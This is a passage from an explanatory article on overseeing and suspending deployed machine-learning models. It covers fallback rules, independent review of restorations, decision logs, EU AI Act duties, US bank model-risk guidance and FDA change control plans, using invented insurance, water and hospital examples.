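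Wrongly restoring a stale model can also cost more than wrongly switching to the fixed rule. A wrong switch costs €12,000 a day, and audits of the shadow model will soon reveal the mistake. A wrong restoration costs the same in ordinary errors, plus an expected €36,000 a day if the model is exposed to the rare large fraud, and the insurer may never recover that money. There is also usually more time to check a restoration, because the fallback is already running.

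People who want the model back in use may judge the evidence too generously. Its developers want to see their work used, and the claims manager may want to clear a backlog. For banks, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge" by people who have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get changes made. It also warns of conflicts of interest between the groups that develop and validate models. A validator who reports to the head of model development would therefore be a poor choice to approve restoration.

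The main objection to making reductions easy is that they can hurt customers. The fixed rule may refuse people in urgent need, and a stop leaves many people waiting. The insurer could let one person make any reduction but require quick confirmation of the harmful ones. A stop, for example, might need confirmation from senior management within an hour. The insurer also needs a deputy on call, because a system that may be making payments from corrupt data shouldn't restart automatically if nobody answers.

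### What the log must contain

The log should let someone who was absent reconstruct each change of authority and find the customers it affected. For each change, it needs:

- the time, the old and new levels, and the person or program that made the change
- the audit score, the counts behind it and the number of unresolved claims
- the versions of the model and its preprocessing, with their thresholds and the monitor's settings
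- the suspected cause, the evidence for it and any objections from staff
- the date by which someone has to renew or end the arrangement

For each claim, the log should contain the actual decision, the model's shadow decision, and the claim's chance of being selected for audit. Staff can't reliably reconstruct that chance later if the selection rule has changed.

Such a log makes it possible to correct past decisions. Suppose the model was stale for five days before the insurer withdrew coastal claims from it. Of the 5,000 claims it decided in that time, 500 were coastal, and it got about 320 of those wrong. With the log, the insurer can reopen the 500 coastal claims instead of all 5,000.

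The insurer should also log each time someone overrules an alarm or refuses a restoration. Otherwise its records will overrepresent the alarms that led to action, and it will misjudge how often alarms are right.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets a new start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some systems for hiring and credit scoring. For systems covered through the product laws in Annex I, such as those for medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

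The Act divides duties between the provider, which develops a system or puts its own name on it, and the deployer, which uses it. An organisation that builds a system for its own use is usually both.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override its outputs and stop it in a safe state |
| 15 | Provider | Achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout the system's life |
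| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that does not conform to the Act, and inform deployers |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs and suspend its use if it may present a risk |

Article 14 does not require a person to approve every decision. Its reference to a safe state matters for the water tank, where a stop button has to pass the valve to a backup instead of only switching off the controller. Article 15 lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve robustness but does not require them in every system. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, where biased outputs affect later inputs. A claims model that retrains only on outcomes from its own decisions could create such a loop.

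The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires the people who oversee a system to have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A rise in errors does not necessarily create such a risk.

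Once a provider learns of such a risk, the European Commission's text of *Article 20* requires it to investigate the causes immediately, together with any deployer that reported it, and to inform the authorities. Neither article sets an error rate or a test period for ending a suspension. The provider must make the system conform to the Act again, but the organisations involved must largely decide for themselves what evidence to require.

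Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months may be too short for insurance, where some outcomes aren't known for years. The logs also may not contain the claims manager's reasons, which the insurer should record separately. Under the article, financial institutions fulfil the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

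The invented claims system might not be high-risk, because Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not list the handling of home or car claims. The water controller could qualify as a safety component in the supply of water. Under the 2026 regulation, this depends on whether the provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A controller that only shifts pumping to cheaper hours would not qualify.

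A refresh can also change a system's legal position. For a high-risk system in use before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design changes significantly after that date. The amended article does not specify whether retraining on new data counts as such a change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

### US guidance for banks

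SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter from 2011, was the main US guidance on model risk at banks until 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators then replaced it with SR 26-2, which recommends effective challenge. One of those two, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its own copy of the 2011 guidance and its handbook on the subject, as it announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026).

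SR 26-2 is not binding, and it states that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. Regulators may still act if poor management of model risk leads to a violation of law or to unsafe or unsound practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so it does not cover the invented insurer, but its advice is still useful.

When a model no longer performs as expected, the Federal Reserve suggests adjusting it, redeveloping it or using an overlay, a correction that staff apply to the model's output. A model should generally be validated before its first use. If a bank urgently needs a model sooner, the guidance recommends telling those affected about its limitations and considering controls such as limits on its use or closer monitoring. Under this guidance, a bank could therefore give a refreshed credit model authority over small loans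 while validation continues.

The guidance's definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software, so a fixed rule that takes over from a model may fall outside the guidance, even when a bank uses the rule for most of its decisions. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents. Under the guidance, a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for excluded tools. The OCC says regulators plan to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents.

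### Prior approval for medical devices

US law requires manufacturers to make a new submission for some significant changes to a medical device. The FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, which let a manufacturer get approval for planned changes in advance, is only a recommendation.

The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts: a description of each planned modification, a protocol for developing, testing and installing it (including how the manufacturer will retrain the model), and an assessment of the benefits and risks. Modifications outside an authorised plan can still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

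Suppose a hospital's scan-reading software becomes less accurate after the hospital buys new scanners. If the plan allows retraining on images from new scanners, the manufacturer can follow the protocol and release the retrained model once it passes the protocol's tests. If accuracy has fallen instead because a new treatment changes how tumours look, and the plan doesn't cover this, the manufacturer may have to make a new submission even if it already has a better model.

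A manufacturer can't avoid this by listing every possible change. According to FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025), the FDA recommends including only a "limited number" of modifications and describing them specifically. The best candidates are probably changes the manufacturer expects and knows how to test, such as new scanners.

While the hospital waits, it can have radiologists read every scan before they see the software's answer. This should not need FDA approval, because it changes how the hospital uses the software without changing the device.
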